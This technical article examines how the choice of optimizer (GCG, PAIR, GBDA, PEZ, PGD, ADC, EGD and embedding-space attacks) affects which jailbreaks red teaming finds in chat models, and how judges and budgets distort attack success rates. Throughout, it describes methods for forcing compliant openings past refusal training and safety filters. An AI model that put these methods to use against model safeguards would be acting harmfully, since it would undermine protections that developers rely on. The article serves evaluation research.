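# How the choice of optimizer shapes which language model vulnerabilities red teaming finds

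## What problem does a red-teaming optimizer solve?

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before someone else does. With a large language model, the attacker writes prompts that draw out behavior the developer tried to prevent, such as giving instructions for a crime or reproducing long passages of copyrighted text. Red teaming traditionally produces a collection of examples, but it is increasingly used to measure models and attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Teams run attacks in bulk, report the share that succeed, and treat that number as evidence that one model is safer, or one attack stronger, than another.

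Most chat models go through refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A prompt that gets the model to comply anyway is a jailbreak. How well refusals hold up varies widely between products. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes tests that the research organization FAR.AI ran in the summer of 2026, using 1,000 random combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques on flagship models. On Grok 4.5, 63 combinations worked for at least three quarters of the requests in some area of misuse, compared with 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The team left out attacks that search step by step against the live target, because running them across the whole sweep would have cost too much. The results therefore don't show whether such a search would have found jailbreaks that work on Claude Fable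 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

An optimizer is the procedure that decides which prompt to try next in a red-teaming search. Some optimizers follow gradients, some mutate prompts and select among the results, and some use another language model to choose the next prompt. If the choice of optimizer changes which failures are found, an evaluation that runs only one will miss some of them. If it changes only how efficiently they are found, running the most efficient optimizer is enough.

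### Searching over tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary $V$ is the fixed list of all its tokens; Llama 2, a common target in attack research, has 32,000. A token can be written as a one-hot vector, a row of $|V|$ numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at that token's place in the list. Multiplying the one-hot vector by a learned table gives the token's embedding, a much shorter row of numbers from which the model computes everything else. One-hot vectors are useful to an attacker because the probability of a reply is a smooth function of their entries, so anyone who has the model's weights can calculate how the probability would change if those entries changed slightly.

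Given some tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole reply is the product over its tokens. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used this to write jailbreaking as an optimization problem. They leave the user's request alone, append a suffix of $L$ free tokens, fix a target reply, and look for the suffix that makes the target most likely. For a target $t = (t_1, \dots, t_T)$ the problem is

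$$\min_{x \in V^L} \mathcal{L}(x), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\,(t_i \mid c(x), t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $c(x)$ is everything the model reads before it replies: the system prompt, the request, the suffix, and the formatting that separates one speaker's turn from the next. $\mathcal{L}$ is the token-forcing loss. Suppose a developer has told a model never to write poetry, and the target is "Sure, here is a poem about rain". If a suffix gives that opening a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6. A better suffix that brings the probability to 50% lowers the loss to about 0.7.

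Zou and colleagues optimized the suffix to make the model start its reply by complying, because a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. A complete answer would have been a poor target because many different answers would comply with a given request, and each fits only that request, whereas they wanted a suffix that works on many. The word "Sure" alone would also have been a poor target, because a suffix that changes the subject and asks for a joke would produce it too.

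A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take $32{,}000^{20} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{90}$ values. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran GCG, a greedy search that swaps one token at a time, on 20-token suffixes for 250 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 128,000 candidates per run. That is about a fifth of the number of suffixes that differ from a given suffix in exactly one token (639,980). Because a run tests so few of the possible suffixes, it is at least plausible that the rule for choosing candidates also determines what the search finds.

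A failed search is also weak evidence that no attack exists. In *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms, the task was to make a model output 10 random tokens by adding a 15-token suffix. One solution is to use the suffix for an instruction to repeat the target. Plain GCG still finished with a mean loss of 4.43 across five models, and GPT-5.5 was the only agent designing attacks that found the repetition solution.

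Other attacks use the same scheme with a different search space or objective. An LLM-driven attacker, a language model that writes and revises prompts, searches over readable text and often uses a judge's rating to guide its search, whereas GCG uses a loss.

### How a judge turns replies into a success rate

A low training loss does not guarantee a jailbreak. *Claudini* tests attacks on a safety filter, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, by tuning them on one query and trying them on 40 others. I-GCG, a published descendant of GCG, reached a training loss of 0.02 and got past the filter on 48% of the test queries. An agent-designed method ended with a higher loss, 0.30, but got past the filter on 75%.

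So something has to read the replies and decide. A judge is a function $J(q, y)$ that takes a request $q$ and a reply $y$ and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. It may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or a language model with a scoring rubric. The attack success rate (ASR) then summarizes the verdicts. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, define it for a budget of $B$ calls to the target, over $n$ requests, as

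$$\mathrm{ASR}@B = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le b \le B} J(q_i, y_{i,b}).$$

The rate counts requests, not attempts, so one success in 100 tries on a request counts the same as a success on the first try.

Judges can disagree about an attack's ASR by more than the attacks themselves differ. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. A check for refusal phrases gave it an ASR of 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks, while a language model with a rubric gave it 2.7%, the lowest. They read the 50 selected replies from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 596 replies. A dedicated classifier detected 97% of the real successes, though about one in six of its positives was false.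 Three general chat models used as judges detected between 6% and 65%. Judges score defenses as well as attacks, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes, so a judge that misses most successes will also make a useless defense look effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that if each request is tried once and the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured attack success rate (ASR) is $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. The judge in the FAR.AI tests was conservative, with a TPR of 76.4% and an FPR of 2.3% against human labels. If half of a set of attacks truly succeeded, the expected ASR under this judge would be about 39%.

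False positives are a much bigger problem when an attack gets many tries per request. At the same 2.3% rate, and assuming independent errors, a request that the attack never breaks has a chance of $1 - 0.977^{100}$, or about 90%, of being counted as broken within 100 tries. (Errors on the same request are probably correlated, which would lower the figure.) *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a case where this effect reversed a ranking. Best-of-N, an attack that samples randomly perturbed versions of a request until one works, had the highest raw ASR, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positives that are real. An attack that uses the judge's rating as its objective carries a further risk, because the search can lead to the judge's mistakes as easily as to real failures. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a separate judge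 for the final count where possible.

### The parts of an attack

Papers often use "the optimizer" loosely for six choices together. The search space is the set of prompts the attack may use, and the objective is the score it is designed to improve. Strictly speaking, only the search rule, which picks the next candidate, is the optimizer. The starting point is the prompt or template where the search begins. Access is white-box if the attack can use the target's weights and gradients, and black-box if it can use only the target's replies. The budget limits how many candidates, replies or arithmetic operations the attack may use.

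Published attacks tend to differ in all six. The table shows roughly how Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR, an LLM-driven attacker, on the same 50 requests.

| Part | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | 20 free tokens added to the request | Whole prompts in ordinary language |
| Objective | Token-forcing loss | Rating from a judge model |
| Search rule | Gradients shortlist single-token swaps, and the best swap tested wins | A language model revises the prompt in light of earlier attempts |
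| Starting point | A filler suffix | Three separate streams of drafts |
| Access | White-box | Black-box |
| Budget | 250 steps with 512 candidates each, then one reply | Up to nine replies |

On Llama 2, GCG scored 18% and PAIR 8% under the rubric judge, but 4% and 60% under the fine-tuned classifier. Even with a perfect judge, the comparison would not show whether greedy swaps search better than rewriting, because the two methods differ in every row of the table.

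The division by access is less strict than it looks in the table. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on small open models, then sent them to commercial chatbots whose weights they did not have. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude. A white-box search can therefore produce an attack on a black-box target, although it optimizes against a different model from the one being attacked.

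A difference in budget alone can make one attack rank above another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine an earlier comparison in which an attack that varies the target's sampling settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The sampling attack drew 392 replies per request and counted the best one, while GCG got a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sent unmodified requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a high temperature, a setting that makes replies more random, and reached an attack success rate of 83%. An optimizer therefore has to beat plain repetition on the same budget to show that its search helps.

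Even when two optimizers have the same budget, its size can affect which one does better. He et al. gave TAP, an LLM-driven attacker, and Best-of-N the same number of calls to Llama 3.1 8B. TAP led 60.5% to 43.5% after 5 calls, but Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5% after 100.

*Claudini* comes close to comparing search rules with everything else held constant. The researchers ran 33 published methods on the same token-forcing loss, with the same suffix length and compute limit. Nine of the methods had parts specific to jailbreaking, such as penalties on refusal phrases, extra weight on the first word of the reply, prepared templates and starting suffixes, or a judge's verdict as reward. The researchers removed most of these parts, keeping a few they considered central to a method. This isolates the search rule, but it changes some attacks greatly. Without its judge, Best-of-N became a hill-climb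 on the loss and finished near the bottom, although the version that He and colleagues ran had done very well at 100 calls. I see no contradiction between these results, since they concern two different attacks with the same name.

### What "finding different failures" can mean

Even if two attacks differ only in their search rule, the claim that they find different failures could mean any of three things.

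The claim that two optimizers find different vulnerabilities could mean that they produce different prompts. This is nearly always true, but an evaluator learns little from it, because two runs of one optimizer from different random starts will usually produce different prompts too.

The claim that two optimizers find different vulnerabilities could mean that they break different requests. Testing this requires comparing their success sets, the sets of test requests that each attack breaks. Two attacks that each break 60 of 100 requests have the same attack success rate (ASR), but together they may break anywhere from 60 requests to all 100. Published ASRs don't show how much the success sets overlap. Chance also produces some difference. If every request breaks with probability one half on each run, independently, two runs of the same attack will together break about 75% of the requests.

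It could also mean that they exploit different weaknesses in the model. This matters most to whoever has to fix the model, because one fix may work for all the failures that share a cause. In the FAR.AI tests, an experienced red-teamer put together 500 combinations by hand, in addition to the random ones. These produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, far more than random search. But the success rates of the two approaches were closely correlated across the ten pairings of model and misuse area, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed. That reading seems reasonable but coarse. Both approaches used the same 67 techniques, so neither could reveal a weakness that those techniques can't exploit, and two attacks can do equally well in a misuse area for unrelated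 reasons.

Evidence for one of these meanings is not evidence for the others, because different prompts may exploit the same weakness, and two separate weaknesses may each lead the model to comply with the same requests. Each meaning therefore needs its own test. Finding out whether attacks exploit different weaknesses requires either examining the model's internals or repairing one weakness and attacking again.

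*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) sorts jailbreaks into those that exploit gaps in safety training, such as encoded text or rare languages; those that use "model psychology", such as personas and social engineering; and those that come from adversarial optimization. It lists as open questions how these kinds resemble and differ from one another, and whether robustness to one transfers to the others. The first two categories explain why a model fails, whereas the third describes how someone found the prompt. An optimized string of gibberish might therefore work by a mechanism of its own, or it might exploit the same weakness as a persona or a rare language.

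## What is lost when tokens are relaxed and rounded back?

Gradient descent works by taking many small steps, but a choice among tokens offers none: each position in a suffix holds one token or another. A relaxation fills in the space between them. At every position the attack stores a weight for each token in the vocabulary, and the weights can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1. For a suffix of $L$ positions, the attack optimizes a table $X$ of weights with

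$$X \in [0,1]^{L \times |V|}, \qquad \sum_{v \in V} X_{iv} = 1 \ \text{ for every position } i.$$

This condition confines each row to a simplex. With three tokens, the simplex is a triangle whose corners are the one-hot vectors, which represent real tokens. All other points are mixtures of tokens. Multiplying a mixture by the embedding table gives a weighted average of token embeddings, $e(X_i) = \sum_v X_{iv}\,e(v)$, which the rest of the network can process as usual even if no token has that embedding.

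A chat window takes only text, so an attack meant for one has to turn the mixtures back into tokens. The usual rule picks the token with the largest weight at each position, though some attacks pick the token with the closest embedding. Two quantities measure the cost:

$$\text{relaxation gap} = \min_{x \in V^L} \mathcal{L}(x) - \min_{X} \mathcal{L}(X), \qquad \text{rounding loss at } X = \mathcal{L}(\mathrm{round}(X)) - \mathcal{L}(X).$$

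The relaxation gap depends on the model and the target reply, not on the search. It can't be negative, because every real suffix is also a mixture, with all the weight on one token at each position. The rounding loss depends on which mixture the search finds. At the best mixture, it is at least as large as the gap, and any excess means that rounding chose the wrong tokens. At other mixtures, it can be smaller than the gap or negative.

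### A problem with three tokens

Suppose the suffix has one position and the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with one-dimensional embeddings −1, 1 and 0.8. The loss for an embedding $e$ is $e^2$, which is lowest at $e = 0$.

| Weights on A, B, C | Embedding | Relaxed loss | Rounds to | Loss after rounding | Rounding loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0 | A or B | 1 | 1 |
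| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | −0.8 | 0.64 | A | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.1, 0, 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.38 | C | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | C | 0.64 | 0 |

An equal mixture of A and B cancels out and has a loss of 0. Rounding it gives A or B, each with a loss of 1, while the best real token, C, has a loss of 0.64. The relaxation gap is therefore 0.64 and the rounding loss is 1. The remaining 0.36 comes from rounding to A or B instead of C.

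Many other mixtures also have a loss of 0, with C's weight anywhere from 0 to 56%. Until C's weight passes 45%, none of them rounds to C. Gradient descent has no reason to prefer one zero-loss mixture to another, so it can easily stop at one that rounds badly. (Rounding to the closest embedding would pick C here, but only because this loss happens to measure distance from 0.)

One remedy is to forbid mixtures that are too even. The Gini index measures evenness:

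$$G(p) = 1 - \sum_{v} p_v^2.$$

The Gini index of the weights is 0 for a real token, 0.18 for a mixture with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 for an equal mixture of two tokens. If the search caps the index at 0.18, the mixture of A and B can no longer reach a loss of 0. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its relaxed loss is 0.64 and its rounding loss is only 0.36, so the relaxed loss better predicts the loss after rounding. The best mixture under this cap is mostly C, which is the right answer.

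But a search that is already near A will still miss C. The limit allows only three separate corners of the triangle, and every path of small steps from A's corner to C's passes through mixtures that the limit forbids. Such limits on evenness, which attack papers call entropy control, bring the relaxed loss closer to the loss after rounding, but they don't ensure that the search ends at the best token.

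### Sampling tokens and snapping to them

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced GBDA, short for gradient-based distributional attack, to fool text classifiers. It searches for a probability distribution over prompts. For each position $i$ and token $v$ it stores a score $\Theta_{iv}$. At each step it adds random noise $g_{iv}$ from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, and converts the result into weights:

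$$\tilde{\pi}_{iv} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)}{\sum_{u}\exp\big((\Theta_{iu} + g_{iu})/T\big)}.$$

The noise gives different tokens the highest score on different draws, each in proportion to its probability. The temperature $T$ controls how much of the weight goes to the highest-scoring token. If two tokens have noisy scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at 0.1. At low temperatures, the model therefore receives inputs very close to real tokens throughout the search.

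In the three-token problem, when A and B have equal probability, each low-temperature GBDA draw is near A or near B, with a loss near 1, and never at the average of the two embeddings, as it is in plain mixing. An average of losses can't be lower than the smallest loss in it, so as the temperature approaches 0, the best distribution puts all its probability on C and the relaxation gap disappears. But the gradient becomes noisy, and for most draws very small, because the output of a softmax (the formula above) barely changes with the scores once one token dominates.

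At practical temperatures the loss is still an approximation, so success during the search doesn't guarantee that a draw of real tokens works. GBDA therefore draws several prompts from the finished distribution and tests each until one succeeds or it reaches its limit. Guo and colleagues tested GBDA on BERT, an early language model, and cut its accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 95.1% to 2.5%. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) presents *Soft-GCG* as a faster continuous version of GCG. Soft-GCG keeps a set of scores for each suffix position and applies the same Gumbel-softmax formula as GBDA.

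PEZ, introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), takes a different approach. Earlier work had shown that optimizing embeddings freely and rounding them at the end badly weakened the prompt. Rounding after every step can instead leave the search stuck on one token, as the toy example shows. At A, where the embedding is −1, the gradient of $e^2$ is −2, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the embedding to −0.8. The closest token is still A, so rounding returns the embedding to −1, and every later step repeats the same move.

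PEZ avoids the trap by keeping an unrounded copy of the prompt. At each step it finds the real tokens closest to the copy, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies it to the copy. In the example the copy moves to −0.8, −0.6 and so on, and after five steps it reaches 0, where C is the closest token. It then keeps crossing the midpoint between A and C. The published algorithm returns the tokens closest to the final copy, so it may return either A or C, depending on when it stops. Recording the best token along the way would fix that.

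PEZ computes every loss on real tokens, so rounding adds no hidden error to the loss. Its gradient can be inaccurate, though, because it describes tiny changes around one token, while the next candidate may be far away. Wen and colleagues borrowed the method from training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values, where it had replaced repeated rounding. They tested it mainly on image generation and text classification. Neither PEZ nor GBDA did well at first against chat models with refusal training. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) suggest that very large models may magnify the difference between a real token and its relaxation, but they don't test the idea.

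### Projected gradient descent

In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) returned to optimizing the token weights directly. They observed that Gumbel-softmax produces samples close to single tokens without pushing the underlying probabilities toward one token. Their attack, PGD, takes an ordinary gradient step on the token weights, then corrects the result twice.

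The first correction projects the weights back onto the simplex by moving them to the closest valid point. Suppose a gradient step leaves three weights at 0.7, 0.5 and −0.1. The projection subtracts 0.1 from each and sets anything negative to 0, which gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. This already helps with rounding because it gives many tokens a weight of exactly 0, which a softmax never does.

The entropy projection then limits the Gini index. It measures how far the weights are from an even split among the tokens still in play, and rescales that distance until the index reaches the target. With a target of 0.18, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.9 and 0.1. The correction takes no account of the loss and simply strengthens whichever token already leads. If the leaders were A and B in the toy example, it would commit the search to A. (The pseudocode in the paper applies the rescaling only to weights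 that are already more concentrated than the target, which would spread them out. This is presumably a misprint, since the stated purpose requires the reverse, but it could trip up anyone who rebuilds the attack from the paper.)

PGD also rounds after every step, measures the loss of the resulting real tokens, and saves the best suffix so far. The search continues from the unrounded mixture, and if the final mixture rounds badly, the attack still has any better suffix it found earlier. If the attack goes too long without improving, it restarts from the saved suffix. A further relaxation lets the suffix change length by gradually raising or lowering each token's weight in the model's attention, the mechanism through which tokens influence one another.

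Geisler and colleagues compared PGD with GBDA and GCG on 100 requests. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna 1.3, an open chat model, the attack success rates after 60 seconds were 87% for PGD, 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. PGD and GBDA ran at almost the same speed, 28.2 and 29.3 steps per second, so extra computation can't explain PGD's higher success rate over GBDA.

The comparison with GCG is weak evidence that PGD was stronger. PGD attacked 25 requests in parallel, and the reported times divide the total by 25, so 60 seconds per request means about 25 minutes for the whole batch. That measure is fair for an evaluator with hundreds of requests to test, but it doesn't show how long a single request would take alone. GCG ran at 0.3 steps per second, or about 18 steps in the minute, compared with the 250 that Nguyen and colleagues allowed it. The four-point difference on 100 requests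 could also be due to chance, and the study measured success by checking for refusal phrases. Half of the requests had already been used to tune PGD's settings. The study made a good case in 2024 that ordinary gradient descent could compete with token swaps, but it doesn't establish how PGD and GCG rank today.

The study's ablation, which tests the method with and without some of its parts, gives little evidence that the entropy projection helps. PGD reached a mean loss of 0.092 with neither variable length nor entropy projection, 0.085 with variable length alone, and 0.078 with both. Each addition lowered the loss by 0.007, which is less than the standard errors of 0.009 to 0.014. Geisler and colleagues credit the choice of relaxation with most of the gain over GBDA. The results are consistent with this, since direct optimization on the simplex did well without either addition.

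Geisler and colleagues also counted how many tokens still had a non-zero weight at each position. For one example request on the 7-billion-parameter Falcon Instruct model, the number fell from about 65,000 to 10. But 10 options at each of 20 positions still make $10^{20}$ possible suffixes, and the weights give little indication of which combinations work. They report that PGD sometimes needs many steps to find a better real suffix, and conclude that effective real prompts seem much harder to find than relaxed ones.

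### Tightening the relaxation during the search

A fixed limit on evenness has to be a compromise. If it is loose, rounding does damage, and if it is tight, the search gets stuck. Hu, Yu and colleagues, in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024), tie the limit to progress instead. Their attack, ADC, begins with weights spread over the whole vocabulary. They found that rounding such mixtures makes the loss jump, because a vector with many non-zero entries is usually far from any one-hot vector. So after each step, ADC keeps only the $S$ largest weights at each position, where

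$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens the model still predicts wrongly}).$$

With ten wrong tokens, $S$ is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. With three it is about 20, and with none it is 1, so only real tokens remain. When $S$ isn't a whole number, ADC gives some positions a higher limit than others. If $S$ is 2.7, for example, 14 of 20 positions keep three tokens and the other six keep two.

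Hu and colleagues also argue against storing scores and converting them to weights with a softmax, as GBDA does. The gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's current weight, so a token whose weight has fallen close to 0 gets almost no gradient and tends to stay there. ADC updates the weights directly, so a token can come back even after its weight reaches 0. A large fixed learning rate, strong momentum and several starting points give the search more chances to escape a poor region.

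On 520 requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, ADC had an attack success rate of 96.2%, compared with 53.8% for GCG, and used 93% as much computation. GCG already succeeded on 99.4% of requests to Vicuna 1.5, so ADC had almost no room to improve on it. ADC also succeeded on 26.5% of requests to Zephyr R2D2, a model trained to resist adversarial attacks, where earlier token-level methods had scored close to 0. Those low scores were therefore partly due to the optimizers.

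The large learning rate makes ADC slow once the loss is low, so Hu and colleagues switched to 100 steps of GCG if the relaxed search hadn't succeeded. This combination reached 96.5% on Llama 2 with 67% of GCG's usual computation. It is sensible because gradient descent covers long distances across the simplex, and token swaps make the final choices, where a relaxed loss is least reliable.

Exponentiated gradient descent, or EGD, stays on the simplex without a separate correction. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, multiply each weight by a factor that depends on its gradient, then divide each row by its sum:

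$$X_{iv} \leftarrow \frac{X_{iv}\exp(-\eta\, \nabla_{iv})}{\sum_u X_{iu}\exp(-\eta\, \nabla_{iu})},$$

where $\nabla_{iv}$ is the gradient of the loss for that weight and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Weights stay positive and sum to 1 automatically. The weakness that Hu and colleagues found in softmax scores mostly doesn't apply, because the multiplying factor doesn't shrink when the weight is small, although a weight of exactly 0 could never recover.

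Staying on the simplex doesn't by itself make rounding safe. On the toy problem, the basic update started from equal weights on all three tokens converges to about 47% A, 26% B and 27% C. The relaxed loss is 0, but rounding gives A, the wrong answer. A smaller learning rate wouldn't help. Each update multiplies the weights by factors that rise or fall steadily with the embedding, and C's embedding lies between those of A and B, so from an equal start C's weight can never become the largest. Using random starting weights, as Biswas and colleagues do, at least makes that possible.

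They also add two terms to the loss. One rewards entropy, which spreads the weights out. The other is equivalent to the negative logarithm of the largest weight in each row, so it concentrates them. The strength of both terms rises from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ during the search. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the work, shows that the average largest weight rises markedly with both terms present. It doesn't test them separately, but the concentrating term must be responsible, since the other works against it. Their proof that EGD converges applies only to the relaxed loss, and only for smooth models and small learning rates. It doesn't cover the version with adaptive step sizes that they actually ran.

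*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) drops the simplex constraint and optimizes the embeddings directly. It adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert e - \bar{e} \rVert^2$, where $\bar{e}$ is the average of all token embeddings. Most token embeddings lie close to that average, so the penalty keeps the search in a region where real tokens are nearby. At the end, the attack replaces each optimized embedding with the closest token.

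The same research group tested the methods on 200 requests per model and counted an attack as successful only if two judge models agreed. The first column of results is for an attack that optimizes embeddings freely and rounds them only at the end.

| Model | Free embeddings, rounded | Regularized relaxation | EGD | PGD | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 6.0% | 38.0% | 20.5% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
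| Vicuna 1.5 | 19.0% | 63.0% | 31.5% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| Mistral | 30.0% | 67.0% | 60.0% | 46.0% | 49.5% |
| Falcon | 19.5% | 54.5% | 50.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% |
| MPT | 20.5% | 52.0% | 45.5% | 24.5% | 43.0% |

Free embeddings and regularized relaxation both optimize an unrestricted set of embeddings and use the same rounding rule, but regularized relaxation adds a penalty, and its ASR was 31.5 to 44 points higher. Some of that gain may come from other changes, such as a learning-rate schedule and limits on gradient size, but the result suggests that rounding depends heavily on where the search ends. Regularized relaxation also beat EGD on all five models, though the results come from separate papers, and the later paper, on EGD, doesn't include regularized relaxation among its baselines.

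PGD did worse than GCG on four of the five models, although it had a small lead in 2024. The comparison behind the EGD results gave every method the same number of steps, which favors GCG because each of its steps tests hundreds of candidates. Biswas and colleagues also had to write their own version of PGD because the original code wasn't public. GCG's 13.5% on Llama 2 is far below the 53.8% that Hu and colleagues measured with different requests, judges and settings, so the table is more useful for comparing columns than for judging any method's full strength.

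### How large is the gap?

Most papers report the success rate after rounding but don't measure the gap itself. Biswas and colleagues write that the error from relaxation was "still large" in their tests even with PGD's entropy projection, but they give no figure. They do show that EGD's median training loss fell to nearly 0 within 200 steps on every model. Yet its attack success rate on Llama 2 was 20.5%, so most attacks failed, either in rounding or because the model didn't follow the target opening with a harmful answer.

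In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a single embedding that made reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, hesitate after each step. With that embedding in front of the question, an 8-billion-parameter model hit its 4,000-token limit on all 50 math problems tested, compared with 2% of problems normally. Rounding the embedding to the closest real token typically undid essentially all of the optimization, returning the loss to where it had been before training.

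They then tried to make the embedding more tolerant of change by adding random noise during training. The search still converged, even with noise ten times as large as the typical spread of values in the model's embedding table, but the loss after rounding stayed high. When they rounded every 300 steps and continued from the real token, the loss jumped each time, and the jumps didn't shrink. Other measures of distance did no better. Training an embedding to tolerate random changes evidently doesn't make it tolerate the particular change that rounding makes.

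These experiments measure rounding loss, so they don't show whether some other token would have worked. For a one-token attack, an evaluator could try every token in the vocabulary, and the best result would be the exact discrete value needed to calculate the relaxation gap. With 20 tokens there are too many combinations to try, so the evaluator can only estimate the gap by comparing the best results from two searches, one over relaxed tokens and one over real tokens.

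*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (late 2026) provides a harmless example of this ambiguity. It looked for a suffix that makes a model answer in German by reproducing the effect of a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations to change its behavior. Twenty freely optimized embeddings succeeded on 29 of 30 prompts with Gemma 2 2B and on 28 of 30 with Qwen3 1.7B, well above a GCG-style search over real tokens. The paper attributes the difference to the discrete search, which could mean that no 20-token suffix has the desired effect, or that one exists and the search missed it. GCG missed a working suffix in the *Claudini* task, so a failed search can't measure the gap between what free embeddings and real tokens can achieve. When the researchers doubled the strength of the steering vector to be matched, Qwen3's success rate with free embeddings fell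 to 70%, largely because it began to return empty replies.

A relaxed prompt can stay close to real tokens and still lose its effect when rounded. *JANUS* (2026), an attack on text-to-image models, bounds the expected error from rounding by the expected distance to real tokens multiplied by a constant $K$, which measures how steeply the objective can change. The bound is correct, but a large $K$ makes it weak. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) makes such small changes to the embeddings of an existing prompt that each one remains closer to its original token than to any other. Rounding therefore returns the original prompt and removes the attack entirely. If changes that small can turn a refusal into compliance, $K$ must be large in the directions the attack uses.

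Gradually forcing the weights toward real tokens has also given uneven results. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) used this approach against process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. With 100 added tokens, one model's score for its input rose from 0.237 to 0.954. Another model's score, from the Qwen family, fell from 0.658 to 0.437, and the paper describes that model as resisting optimization entirely. But the search was supposed to raise the score, so the drop means that the search failed, and the obvious next test would be a different search rule.

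### Attacks that stay in embedding space

An attacker who runs an open-weight model can skip rounding and feed embeddings straight into the network. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre et al., 2024) did this by adding embeddings after a request and adjusting them all at once, with no limit on how far they could move, to make a compliant opening more likely. With a separate attack optimized for each request, every request succeeded on every model except Vicuna, where the lowest figure was 99.4%. These rates are cumulative, meaning that a request counts as broken if any reply during the optimization complied. In one setting, the rate was 68.5% when only the first reply that began with the target opening was counted.

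When Biswas and colleagues rounded attacks of this type, the ASR on Llama 2 was 6% (see the table above). The difference between the two studies isn't a clean estimate of rounding loss, because they used different requests and judges and the cumulative count favors the unrounded attacks. But those factors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference, especially given what Zhang and colleagues saw when they rounded.

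Free embeddings can take far more values than typed tokens, so they reach weaknesses that typed prompts may not. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so each token holds about 15 bits of information and a 20-token suffix holds about 300. A single free embedding in the same model has 4,096 adjustable numbers. Most possible embeddings are unlike anything the model received in training, including refusal training, and no typed text produces them. Optimized embeddings also tend to work less well outside the exact setup they were optimized for. Wen and colleagues optimized prompts of eight tokens and prompts of eight free embeddings to describe an image, then passed both to an image generator. On one set of images, the real tokens scored 0.697 for similarity and the free embeddings scored 0.408, even though the generator used the same text encoder as the model that guided the search.

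For an open-weight model, then, a successful embedding attack demonstrates a real threat, since anyone can download the weights and repeat it. It also shows that refusal training left the underlying ability in place. Schwinn and colleagues used this to test unlearning, which is meant to delete knowledge from a trained model. They attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and recovered significantly more information than direct questions did. The target replies in these attacks contained only a cooperative opening, without the answer. That precaution matters, because with thousands of adjustable numbers an attack could otherwise supply the very information it claims to extract. (Sampling many replies at a well-chosen temperature also turned out to be a strong attack on the unlearned model, with no optimized input at all.)

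A successful embedding attack shows much less about a model that outsiders can reach only through text. It doesn't show whether any typed prompt has the same effect, how long it would take to find one, or which requests are most exposed. An evaluator who included it in an ordinary ASR would be counting failures that users may have no way to cause. But if an embedding attack succeeds on a request and no token search has, the behavior is present in the model, and it may be worth searching further with real tokens for that request.

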